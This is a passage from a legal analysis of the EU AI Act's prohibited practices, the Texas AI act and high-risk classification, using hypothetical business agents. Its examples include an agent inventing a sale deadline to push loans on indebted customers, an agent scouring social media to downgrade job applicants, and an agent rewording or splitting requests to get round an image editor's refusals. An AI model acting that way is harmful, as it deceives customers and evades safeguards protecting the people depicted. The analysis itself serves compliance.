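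Point (b) requires the system to exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", rather than to use a particular kind of technique. The Commission gives extreme poverty as an example of such a situation and accepts that temporary conditions such as unemployment or over-indebtedness may count. Loneliness does not count, because anyone may experience it, although a system that preyed on lonely people could still fall under point (a). Like point (a), point (b) requires significant harm and distorted behaviour, which may be either the system's objective or its effect. It does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision because, the Commission explains, these people already have less capacity to protect themselves.

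### An agent that pressures indebted customers

Suppose a furniture shop uses Firm I's agent to answer customers in its chat window and fill in their orders. During a one-week sale, the manager tells the agent to sell as many sofas on credit as it can. The agent can open customers' accounts, and it finds that people who have missed several repayments give in most easily. It tells them the offer ends in ten minutes, although the sale runs until Sunday, and that refusing may make it harder for them to get credit later. It fills in the loan application while they are still asking questions, so they only have to click to accept. A customer with €6,000 of overdue debt borrows another €3,000 at a high interest rate.

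The shop is using the agent professionally, so the ban applies to it. Over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation, and the agent exploits it by singling these customers out for pressure. They agree to loans they would otherwise have refused. The manager did not ask for this, but the ban covers a use that has this effect even if nobody intended it. A further €3,000 of debt is likely to do serious harm to someone already in arrears, and the harm may last for years and grow with interest. This use very probably breaks point (b).

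The false deadline is a deceptive technique, so point (a) could also apply. When both points could apply, the Commission would choose between them by the practice's dominant feature. Here that is the targeting of people in debt, which points to (b). If the agent gave every customer the same false deadline, (a) would fit better.

Proving the case would depend largely on records. An authority could compare the messages the agent sent to customers in arrears with those it sent to everyone else, and check how many in each group took out loans. A shop that kept no record of the conversations would find it hard to show that the agent had treated both groups alike. The amount of money also matters, because if the agent had used the same trick to sell a €15 lamp, the harm would probably be too small for either ban.

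Ordinary advertising is not manipulation in itself. Suppose the agent tells every customer that it is an AI system working for the shop, gives the real end date of the sale and the full cost of the loan, and leaves the application blank until the customer asks for it. It praises the sofa warmly, and some buyers later regret the purchase. Point (a) does not apply, because the agent has used none of the three kinds of technique. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate in its information and respectful of people's ability to judge for themselves.

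But honesty rules out a breach only of point (a), since point (b) does not depend on a technique. One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that directs advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble. The advertisements do not have to be false. If the shop's agent offered expensive loans only to customers in arrears, because they were the most desperate, it could break point (b) without lying. Our furniture shop passes because it treats all its customers alike. It may still look at a customer's debts to protect them, for example by not offering a loan they cannot afford, as long as it follows the rules on credit and data protection.

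Both bans protect people, so they are hard to apply when one agent deals with another. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives the false deadline to User U's shopping agent, which pays without asking U. No person has read the message, so it is hard to say that the chatbot impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. U could reasonably argue that the agent's decision counts as U's own because the agent acted on U's instructions, but none of the Commission's examples of manipulation involves such a case. If the agent passes on the false deadline and U then approves the purchase, the ordinary test applies.

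### Social scoring in a recruitment office

The ban on social scoring covers private firms as well as governments. It applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time" based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to worse treatment. The score may be a number, a ranking or a label. For the ban to apply, the treatment must also take place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

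Employer D's agent is not doing social scoring if it ranks applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description, because applicants supplied that information for that purpose. But suppose a recruiter also tells the agent to check that applicants are reliable, and it searches for each applicant's name and reads years of social media posts. If it moves one person down the list because of a landlord's complaint and another because of a quarrel with a neighbour, D is treating them worse because of behaviour in unrelated parts of their lives.

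D's reliability check looks much like an example the Commission gives from the public sector. In that example, a labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who gets help finding work. The agency may consider their age and education, but it breaks the ban by adding unrelated information such as marital status, chronic illness or addiction.

The least certain condition is the period of time. The Commission looks at the period the data covers and excludes a one-off rating that uses data from a single, specific context. On that view, a search lasting a few minutes can meet the condition if it draws on years of posts. But the Act's wording could also mean that the evaluation itself must last for some time, in which case a single search might fall outside the ban.

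Even if a recruiter makes the final choice, the ban can still apply to D if the score plays a sufficiently important part in the decision. In an inspection, D and the provider, each within its own responsibilities, would have to show that the data came from a related context and that the treatment was justified. The practical remedy is to tell the agent which sources it may open and to record those it opens.

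Scoring is often lawful. A shopping site may give faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods if everyone else can still use the normal process. A lender may assess a borrower's income and expenses, and an employer may carry out specific evaluations of its staff. In each case, the data must be relevant to the purpose and the consequences must be proportionate.

### Collecting faces and inferring emotions

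An agent that can browse the web can also save photographs. The face-scraping ban applies only if the agent collects facial images from the internet or CCTV without looking for particular people, and adds them to a database that can be used for facial recognition. A database can meet this condition even if it has other uses.

D's agent opens the profile photographs of forty applicants whom D has already identified, and D is not building such a database. A security firm would break the ban if it told the agent to go through a city's public social media pages and save every face so that staff could search for matches. The firm would still break the ban if it collected the faces one neighbourhood at a time until it had the same result, or if the agent obeyed the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. The ban does not cover voice recordings, or faces that a developer collects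 to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people.

Employer D could break the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace with one careless request. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment and probation. If a recruiter asks the agent to watch recorded interviews and note which applicants seemed enthusiastic, D is using an AI system to infer their emotions.

Whether the ban on inferring emotions applies depends on what the agent observes and what it concludes. The agent may report that a candidate smiled, but not that she was happy. It may describe the tone of a cover letter, because the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. Typing rhythm is biometric data, so the ban covers inferring from it that an employee is anxious. The ban does not cover tiredness or pain, which count as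 physical states rather than emotions.

The Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data. It takes this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, to keep the rules consistent, but the ban itself does not mention biometric data. An employer that has an agent search staff emails for signs of unhappiness is therefore relying on an interpretation that a court could reject.

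It is also unclear whether the ban applies when the agent comments on someone's emotions without being asked. Suppose D asks for a summary of a video meeting, and the agent adds that one employee looked annoyed. The Commission regards systems that monitor the emotional tone of such calls as prohibited, but a single unrequested remark is less obviously a use of AI "to infer emotions". D should tell the agent to leave such remarks out, particularly if a manager will read the summary.

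The exceptions for medical and safety reasons are narrow. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, but not to monitor staff for burnout or general stress. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. The ban does not protect customers, so a call centre may use AI to detect that a caller is angry, though it may not track the emotions of the employee who answers.

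### Where data protection and consumer law also apply

A use that Article 5 does not ban may still be unlawful. The bans have demanding conditions, and other EU law often applies to the same conduct under less demanding ones. A firm also cannot use an exception in the AI Act to excuse a breach of another law.

Consumer law is the clearest example. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if the harm is not significant. The false deadline for the €15 lamp may therefore break this directive, although the AI Act probably does not ban it. Even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. If the seller is an online platform such as a marketplace, the Digital Services Act also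 forbids it from designing its interface in ways that mislead or coerce users.

Whenever the agent handles information about identifiable people, the GDPR requires the firm to have a legal basis, to be fair and open, and to use no more data than it needs. D's reliability check is open to challenge on each of these points, even if a court decided that it was not social scoring. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can be such a decision even when another organisation makes the final choice. The agent's ranking may also count as one if D's recruiters simply follow it.

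The AI Act bans indiscriminate scraping of facial images to build a recognition database, and the Commission considers that no legal basis in the GDPR could justify it either. Owners who stop adding to an old database no longer break the AI Act's ban, but the database remains subject to data protection law.

The match is less exact for emotions. The AI Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that the data allow anyone to identify the person. A recording of an employee's voice could therefore count as biometric data for the ban but not for the GDPR's special rules. The GDPR's ordinary rules would still apply if the employer could tell whose voice it was. Employment law may add limits, because EU countries can protect workers more strictly than the AI Act does, and employers may have to consult staff before introducing such technology.

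The Consumer Credit Directive also forbids lenders to use information from social networks when assessing whether a customer can repay a loan, so the furniture shop could not let its agent look through a customer's social media pages for this purpose. Complying with rules like these also helps a firm under the AI Act, because the Commission treats compliance as a sign that a practice is lawful persuasion or legitimate scoring. It still assesses each case on its facts.

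### The Commission's 2026 review of the list

The European Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs to change. It published its first findings in May 2026, in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*. It would support a new ban only if an AI practice undermined EU values or fundamental rights without falling under Article 5, and if other EU law left a gap. The Commission cannot add a ban itself, because the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the regulation.

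Most of the national representatives the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list, mainly because they had little experience with the existing bans. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed further bans. The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had collected, mostly from news reports, between January 2024 and May 2025. About 30% seemed relevant enough to examine closely, and around two thirds of those concerned practices that Article 5 banned or might need to ban. These figures are only rough, because the incident summaries were short and often unverified.

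The Commission found one gap, concerning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, which the two bans added in 2026 now address. It decided to keep monitoring several other practices, including scams, manipulative and addictive design, and companion chatbots, as well as AI in debt collection, which some respondents wanted to class as high-risk. One country suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing law probably covered that risk but agreed to monitor it.

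The review does not mention AI agents. That omission is only weak evidence that the list suits them, because the incidents the review drew on stop in May 2025 and nobody had yet enforced the bans. On its separate guidance page about agents, the European Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people as particularly relevant, and says providers may need to build safeguards into an agent's design to comply. The next annual review of the list is due in 2026, and the Commission has asked national authorities to consider whether the bans adequately address malicious applications with a high potential for misuse.

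## Judging when foreseeable misuse makes the tool itself unlawful

Firm I's desktop agent can do much of what Article 5 bans, because it can do almost anything a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. A business customer that has it collect strangers' faces for a recognition database breaks the law. It is less clear whether Firm I also breaks the law by selling the agent. Banning every tool that somebody might misuse would remove most useful software from the market, but sellers would have little reason to build in safeguards if they were never held responsible for misuse.

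Three legal tests differ on when foreseeable misuse makes a tool itself unlawful. Under the European Commission's guidance on general-purpose systems, the answer depends on how likely a banned use is and what the provider has done to prevent it. Since December 2026, Article 5 has contained a more detailed safeguards test, but only for intimate images made without consent and for child sexual abuse material. The Texas test depends mainly on what the supplier intended.

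### The Commission's guidance on general-purpose systems

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the Article 5 bans to every AI system, including general-purpose ones. Providers should not release a system that is "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a banned way. They should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and authorities must be able to verify that the safeguards work. They should also exclude banned uses in their terms and explain in their instructions what human oversight the system needs. Deployers should not bypass the safeguards.

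The Commission holds providers responsible because nearly all the original bans cover supplying a system as well as using it. That does not establish how likely the misuse has to be, so the Commission largely set the threshold of reasonable likelihood itself.

How much a provider must do depends on the ban. For a general-purpose chatbot that might manipulate people, the Commission expects measures before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user controls. It expects less where a ban depends on a specific purpose. For example, the provider of a system that can recognise emotions may not know whether a customer is using it at work, or whether the medical or safety exception applies. Clear terms and instructions may then be the main safeguard, but the provider must still act if it learns that a customer is misusing the system.

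Firm I could therefore instruct its agent not to rate job applicants' moods, and forbid this use in its terms. If someone reports that Employer D's recruiters are doing it anyway, Firm I should investigate and stop them. It does not have to check all of D's screenshots for misuse, because the Commission does not want monitoring to become general surveillance of deployers. These responsibilities continue after the sale, so an update that lets the agent listen to video calls would need a new check.

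The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, but the law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), expects courts and authorities to find them persuasive. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) already relies on them in *Prohibited practices* to explain the term "use". A provider would take a considerable risk by ignoring the guidelines, but could still lose in court after following them, because Article 5 does not make reasonable safeguards a general defence.

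### The safeguards test for intimate images and child abuse material

The two bans added in 2026 have their own legally binding test. Draft guidelines on the bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Until the Commission adopts a final version, the main guides are the text of Article 5 and the recitals to the amending regulation. The recitals explain the legislators' reasons but do not bind in the way the articles do.

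Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular generation or manipulation, so consent to the original photograph is not enough. Under recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a picture can be realistic even if its setting is absurd, as long as the person looks credible. The ban does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions of a body. It also does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening, that do not increase the exposure or change the sexual activity.

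Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as a 2011 EU directive defines it, with no exception for consent. The ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence. Examples in the recitals include police investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban.

#### When the provider breaks the ban

Under paragraph 1a of Article 5, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, placing a system on the market or putting it into service breaks these bans in only two situations. One is when the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The clearest example is an app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph.

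The other situation concerns systems with lawful purposes, and all of these conditions must hold:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- A user can get that output without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

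The word "reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. An image editor that produces a forbidden picture in three out of ten ordinary attempts would easily meet the condition. But paragraph 1a sets no minimum rate, and one success in ten thousand attempts could still matter for a service that handles millions of requests a day.

An intended purpose can also be partly lawful. Suppose a company sells a tool for making nude portraits of consenting adults. Under Recital 12, the provider should distribute the tool with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the user confirms "I have permission" would hardly do this, because the depicted person may never have seen the checkbox.

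#### How recital 12 measures adequacy

Safeguards are adequate under the European Union's recital 12 if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider cannot rely on a filter that tests show rarely works, even if its competitors use the same one. A filter that stops most attempts may also be inadequate if much better ones are available.

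The recital gives examples of measures at several stages. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, check the user's request, and classify the output before showing it. It can also restrict certain uses, detect abuse, and give people a way to report it. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system, so a small company with a photo-retouching tool may not need all of them. But it needs evidence that the measures it chooses work, because the recital requires a demonstrable effect.

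A provider must also prepare for users who try to get around the safeguards, for example by rewording a request that the system has refused. If the provider keeps control of the system through a website or platform, its measures may include following up on cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

Paragraph 1a of the article requires safeguards "to reliably prevent" the output, while recital 12 differs slightly and accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article takes precedence, but a court would probably read them together and not demand perfection, because requiring perfection would leave the words "reasonable and adequate" with little meaning. Nobody has yet said what failure rate is low enough, and that figure may decide most disputes. The guidelines, still in draft, could give at least some indication.

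#### Why the deployer must have the forbidden purpose

A deployer breaks these bans only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. If Employer D's marketing staff use a badly protected image editor to improve product photographs, D does not break the ban, even though the editor's provider may have. D also does not break it if the staff ask for a swimwear advertisement and the editor produces a nude picture of a real model. But D cannot defend a deliberate request for forbidden material by arguing that the provider should have blocked it. The ban also applies if a deployer gets round good safeguards or misuses a lawful tool to make the material.

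This division is sensible because a customer usually cannot inspect a provider's training data or test its filters. But the purpose requirement leaves a gap when an agent chooses the means itself. Suppose D tells the agent to make a post "more eye-catching", and it produces a sexualised picture of an employee. D did not have the forbidden purpose, so responsibility under Article 5 would depend on the providers' safeguards. If D's staff see the picture and repeat the instruction, however, an authority could much more easily infer that they wanted such a picture.

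A man who makes such a picture at home is normally a private user, so the ban doesn't apply to him. But if doing so is a crime in his country, the Commission's view that crime is never purely personal could still make him a deployer. This reading combines a 2025 guideline with a ban written a year later, and no court has tested it.

#### Open releases

Article 2 exempts free and open-source AI systems from much of the AI Act, but the Commission notes that the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, which contains the Act's bans.

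Recital 12 takes the form of release into account when a provider has to correct misuse. A company that runs an image editor on its own servers can block a newly discovered method of misuse for all users at once, but one that has published the editor for download cannot change the copies already on other people's computers. A regulator could still reasonably expect it to repair the version it offers. The allowance concerns correction after release, so the provider must still have adequate safeguards when it publishes the system. Those safeguards arguably matter more for a download, because the provider may be unable to fix the copies later.

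The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" is likely to be hard to apply. Turning off a filter in a settings file is surely not significant, and retraining the model on thousands of pictures probably is. Many cases fall in between, such as installing an add-on that someone else published. If installing it takes one click, the modification is trivial for the user, even though the add-on's developer may have done a lot of work.

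It is also unclear whether Article 5 covers model files published without any interface, because it bans certain AI systems and a model on its own may not be a system. If it is not, the ban would apply to whoever builds an app around the model, but perhaps not to the company that published it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the EU's rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

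Their research also shows that the trade extends beyond the providers of AI systems. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which placed a link to an AI generation tool beside the politician's biography or portrait. Eight women appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. The headline finding is that deepfake pornography depicts or is associated with one in six women members. That figure also counts names that merely remained in search results, so it is better evidence of widespread targeting than of how many such images exist.

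A gateway site that only links to another company's tool does not obviously place an AI system on the market. Shultz and colleagues would give app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars their own duties and make them liable for failing to prevent the abuse. That would go well beyond paragraph 1a, which covers only those who supply or use the system.

### The Texas intent test

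The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* defines an AI system much as the EU does, and it covers companies that do business in Texas or make products that Texans use. The codified text gives 1 January 2026 as its effective date.

The Texas Act's provision on sexual images forbids anyone to develop or distribute an AI system "with the sole intent" of producing, helping to produce or distributing visual child pornography or deepfakes that violate the state's Penal Code. A general-purpose agent or an ordinary image editor has many other purposes, so its supplier would almost never have that sole intent, even if it knew some customers were misusing the product and did little about it. The word "sole" may even help the maker of a nudification app, who could claim the app was also meant for consenting adults. A court need not believe that claim, but the state would have to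 disprove it.

The intent requirement varies across the Act. A separate rule on systems that hold sexual text conversations while imitating a child covers anyone who "intentionally" develops or distributes one, and it omits the word "sole". The manipulation rule covers developing or deploying a system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The discrimination rule requires an intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse outcome for a protected group is not enough by itself to prove that intent. If Employer D's agent ranked women lower without anyone intending it, D would probably not breach this rule, but other discrimination law might still apply.

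Under section 552.105(e) of the Act, a court also may not hold a defendant liable if "another person uses" the defendant's system in a prohibited manner. Read literally, this could protect the maker of a nudification app from liability for its own breach once a customer used it. The Texas law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* describes the clause more narrowly, as a rule that defendants are not liable for another person's use. That reading is more sensible, because otherwise the ban on developing such systems would have almost no effect.

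Another defence protects a defendant that discovers a violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines. It also covers violations found through an internal review, if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Jackson Walker describes compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right, but the Texas Legislature's wording mentions it only as a condition for relying on an internal review.

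Only the state's attorney general can sue under these rules, and must first give the company 60 days to cure the violation. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot cure is between $80,000 and $200,000. Courts must interpret the Act broadly to promote its stated aims, which include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". An attorney general might argue from this that a supplier who carries on after clear warnings intends the result, but that would fall far short of proving that the result was the supplier's sole intent.

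The differences between the three tests are easiest to see side by side.

| | Commission guidance | Article 5(1a) | Texas rule on sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Not binding on courts | Binding | Binding |
| When the supplier is at fault | A banned use is reasonably likely and the supplier has not taken feasible, proportionate measures | The forbidden output is the intended purpose, or is foreseeable and reproducible without adequate safeguards | The supplier's sole intent is to make, help make or distribute the material |
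| Value of good safeguards | They count in the supplier's favour | They prevent a breach, unless the forbidden output is the intended purpose | The rule does not require them, but they may be evidence of intent |
| After a customer misuses the system | The supplier should act on what it learns | Safeguards must include correcting observed or reported misuse | The supplier does not answer for the customer's use |
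| The person who uses the system | Any misuse that meets a ban's conditions counts | Must have the forbidden purpose | Outside this rule, but the Penal Code may apply |

### An agent that operates someone else's image editor

Suppose a customer gives Firm I's agent a photograph of a colleague and, without her knowledge, tells it to make a realistic nude picture of her. The agent has no image generator of its own, so it opens an online editor sold by Firm E, an unrelated company. It uploads the photograph and types a description. An image model inside the editor changes the picture, and the agent saves the result.

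The editor plainly "generates or manipulates" the picture, so Firm E's position depends on its safeguards. It is much less clear whether the agent does so. On a narrow reading, only the system that produces the new image generates it, and the agent has just passed on a request. The Commission's advice to give the bans a narrow interpretation supports this reading, as does a comparison with the Texas Act, which expressly mentions "assisting or aiding in producing" the material, while Article 5 does not.

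On a broader reading, the agent manipulates the photograph by operating the editor, as a person would with a mouse. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems whose outputs influence virtual environments, and an agent's clicks do this. Paragraph 1a also refers to a system's capabilities and user-facing functionalities, which could include the ability to use other programs. The text does not limit responsibility to one system per picture, so the agent and the editor could both count as generating it.

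If Firm E's editor is instead a traditional program without AI, Article 5 does not apply to it because it is not an AI system. Suppose the agent uses it to select part of the photograph, paste in part of another and blend the edges. The agent is then the only AI system involved and chooses every change, so there is a strong argument that it "manipulates" the picture. But it would be odd if Firm I became responsible only when the agent used a traditional editor, since the colleague suffers the same harm either way.

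The case is harder if Firm E's AI editor refuses the first request, because the agent might reword it or split the job into small edits that each look harmless. Firm E must prepare for foreseeable ways around its safeguards, and persistent agents are now foreseeable. But Firm I's agent received the whole instruction in plain language, while Firm E's editor received only fragments, so Firm I is better placed to prevent the picture by having its agent refuse at the start. Recital 12 lists both refusal training and checks on the user's request, and both work as well for an agent as for an image generator.

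Under the Commission's guidance, Firm I would be expected to take that step if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, because the guidance gives responsibility to whoever can best prevent it. But the guidance cannot settle whether Firm I is liable for this picture, because paragraph 1a limits a provider's breach to the two situations it sets out. If a court decides that the agent generates or manipulates the picture, Firm I needs adequate safeguards. If it decides that only the editor does, Firm I has no duty under this ban, although its contract with Firm M may well require the same precautions.

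In Texas, neither Firm I nor Firm E would be likely to breach the rule on sexual images, because both products have ordinary uses and neither company has the sole intent of producing unlawful material. The rule's words "assisting or aiding" could still describe what the agent did, so it would hardly matter which program made the picture. The state would have to use other laws and pursue the person who gave the instruction.

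The customer's position in the EU depends on the setting. A self-employed designer who makes the picture for work is a deployer with the forbidden purpose. If one of D's recruiters makes it secretly on an office computer, D probably does not share that purpose. The Commission treats employees as part of the employer when they act within its procedures and under its control, which does not seem to describe this recruiter.

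Firm M's model chose the clicks and wrote the description, but Article 5 does not directly apply to Firm M in this case because it supplied the model, not the agent. Firm I can use the model's built-in refusals as one safeguard, but it should test them inside its own product, because a model that refuses to describe such a picture may still click through an editor's menus.

Firm I would be wise to assume that its agent generates the picture. Blocking such requests would interfere with very few lawful tasks, while being wrong about Article 5 would have much more serious consequences.

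### Whether the safeguards test should cover the other bans

Because of the strict "only" in paragraph 1a, providers of image generators currently do not break the ban when a determined user gets past their safeguards, as long as those safeguards are adequate and the forbidden output is not the intended purpose. A provider whose agent manipulates a customer despite similar precautions can rely only on non-binding guidance. Extending the safeguards test to the original bans would give providers and courts a clearer rule, and it would require little more of providers than the Commission already expects.

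A safeguards test would also close a gap for general-purpose agents. The words "for this specific purpose" may let the provider of such an agent escape several bans even if it knows that employers often use the agent to read workers' emotions. The test suits a product whose purpose the user chooses, because it would look at what the agent foreseeably does and how easily the provider could prevent it.

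The main objection is that many of the other bans depend on facts that a provider cannot see. For example, the ban on inferring emotions protects a call centre's employees but not its callers, whose words and tone of voice could be identical. A provider cannot see consent in a photograph either, but it can refuse to make realistic nude pictures of identifiable people unless it has a reliable way to check consent. Refusing to discuss emotions at all would do far more harm, since it would also stop an autistic person from using the agent to understand a conversation. Checking every customer's circumstances instead could lead to the general monitoring that the Commission wants to avoid.

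Testing would also be harder. A provider can send an image generator ten thousand requests and count the forbidden pictures, but it cannot easily measure in advance how often a sales agent will cause significant financial harm, or whether a ranking of people will lead to unfair treatment in an unrelated setting. Vague standards might push small providers to block useful features, because they would risk the AI Act's highest fines.

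This objection is somewhat weaker for desktop agents, which often have access to much more context than an image model does. An agent that opens recruitment software and plays a recorded interview has good evidence that the person in it is a job applicant. An agent told to save every face from a city's social media pages can identify the banned practice from the instruction itself. The case for extending the provider's half of the test is therefore fairly strong for face scraping, and reasonable for emotion inference when the screen shows a workplace setting. It is much weaker for social scoring, because the unfair treatment may happen months later in another organisation.

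It would be a mistake to copy the deployer's half of the test into the bans on manipulation and exploitation, because those bans already cover harmful effects that nobody intended, such as the furniture shop's agent pressing loans on customers in debt. If the shop broke the law only when it used the agent for that purpose, the manager could argue that the agent was just told to sell sofas. Even the provider's half would need careful drafting, because the word "only" could create a loophole in the bans the test is meant to strengthen.

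## Deciding whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk

A use that is not banned may still be high-risk. Article 6 of the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A medical device may qualify this way, but a desktop agent rarely will. The second is when the system's use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

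Within these areas, only the listed uses make a system high-risk. In employment, they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. In essential services, they include assessing a person's creditworthiness. The list does not cover booking a restaurant table.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, whether or not anyone has used it for that purpose yet. The provider must assess that purpose before putting the system on the market. This is difficult for Firm I because its agent can rank applicants, judge a borrower's finances or book a table without any change to its code. Classifying by capability alone would make almost every good assistant high-risk, but if only the uses Firm I specifically named counted, it could avoid the category by being vague.

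### The listed uses that an office agent might reach

The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The Commission interprets "evaluate candidates" broadly, to include any score, ranking or written judgement of someone's suitability that appreciably influences the choice, even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Comparing candidates' experience with a job description, one of Employer D's borderline tasks, is therefore a listed use. A summary that repeats an applicant's employment history without judging it may not count as evaluation.

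The classification also depends on whom the agent is working for. If a job seeker asks it to rank vacancies or adapt a CV to one of them, the European Commission considers the use outside Annex III because the job seeker, rather than the employer, controls it.

The rule on credit covers only assessments of natural persons, so reading a limited company's balance sheet does not make an agent high-risk. The rule also applies only to essential services, which include ordinary loans, mortgages, housing and electricity but not premium credit cards or holiday loans. A provider that relies on this distinction must be able to show that its system is meant only for non-essential services. The furniture shop's agent could explain a loan application to a customer without becoming high-risk, but judging whether the customer could repay would probably make it high-risk. The rule exempts systems whose main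 intended use is detecting financial fraud.

### The draft test for general-purpose systems

For a system with many purposes, the European Commission looks at everything the provider tells its customers, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertising and technical documentation. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or positioning of the product effectively promote them.

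A provider that says nothing about high-risk uses may therefore have a high-risk system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a different approach, in which the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose by choosing what to do with it. The user may then take on a provider's duties under Article 25. This approach fits how people use these tools, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which bases the intended purpose on the provider's intention. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the draft confirms that the provider determines the purpose.

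The Commission's draft test is weak where it relies partly on foreseeability to count unmentioned uses as part of a product's intended purpose. The Act distinguishes intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside that purpose, so a court might object that failing to mention a use is not the same as intending it. The Commission's best answer is that "does any office task" is already a statement of purpose, and a firm that sells its product this way has little ground to object when an authority applies that statement as written.

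The draft is not binding and could still change. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, lists 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation and the end of the year as the planned adoption date. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version yet, so the May text remains the best indication of how authorities will apply Article 6.

### Two versions of Firm I's documents

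Suppose Firm I wants to keep its agent out of the high-risk category. The terms of service in both sets of documents below contain the same exclusion.

| Document | Version that should keep the agent out | Version that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Sales page | Offers help with travel, spreadsheets and filing, and says next to these examples that the agent is not for hiring, credit checks or other Annex III uses | Promises to handle "any task in your office" and shows the agent turning a folder of CVs into a shortlist |
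| Instructions | Tell customers not to score, rank or filter applicants, and explain which recruitment tasks are also off limits | Include a sample request to compare fifty CVs with a job description |
| Technical documentation | Describes the same permitted tasks and the same limits | Reports how accurately the agent picks the best candidates |
| Terms of service | Forbid every high-risk use listed in Annex III | Forbid every high-risk use listed in Annex III |

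In the second version, the sales page and instructions promote what the terms forbid, so the exclusion fails. In the first, the agent could still rank applicants if asked, but every document excludes that use. The draft does not expressly require Firm I to make the use technically impossible. Having the agent decline such requests would still be sensible, because the exclusion looks less sincere if the agent routinely ranks applicants anyway.

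Firm I's actual position is between these two. It sells the agent as an all-purpose assistant, and its sales page might never mention recruitment. If only the terms and instructions exclude high-risk uses, the broad promise on the sales page still conflicts with them. The European Commission wants limits described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials, so Firm I should add them to the sales page. It should also brief its sales staff, because under the Act a provider's statements are evidence of intended purpose. A salesperson who tells D that other customers use the agent to screen applicants could undermine the written exclusions.

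Excluding recruitment alone would not be enough either, because an agent that could still be used to grade students or assess borrowers could be high-risk because of those uses. Firm I could instead accept the classification, but an agent sold for every purpose would then have to meet the requirements for many unrelated uses. Most vendors will presumably exclude every use listed in Annex III from their general product and sell a separate edition for any high-risk use they want to support. In its discussion of credit scoring, the European Commission would limit the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose, which would make such an edition more manageable.

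A customer that ignores a consistent exclusion may become the provider. The exclusion therefore determines who has the provider's duties, but it doesn't reduce the risk to applicants of being ranked.

### Exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though their purpose is on the Annex III list. The provider has to show that the system is intended for at least one of these:

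- a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing files.

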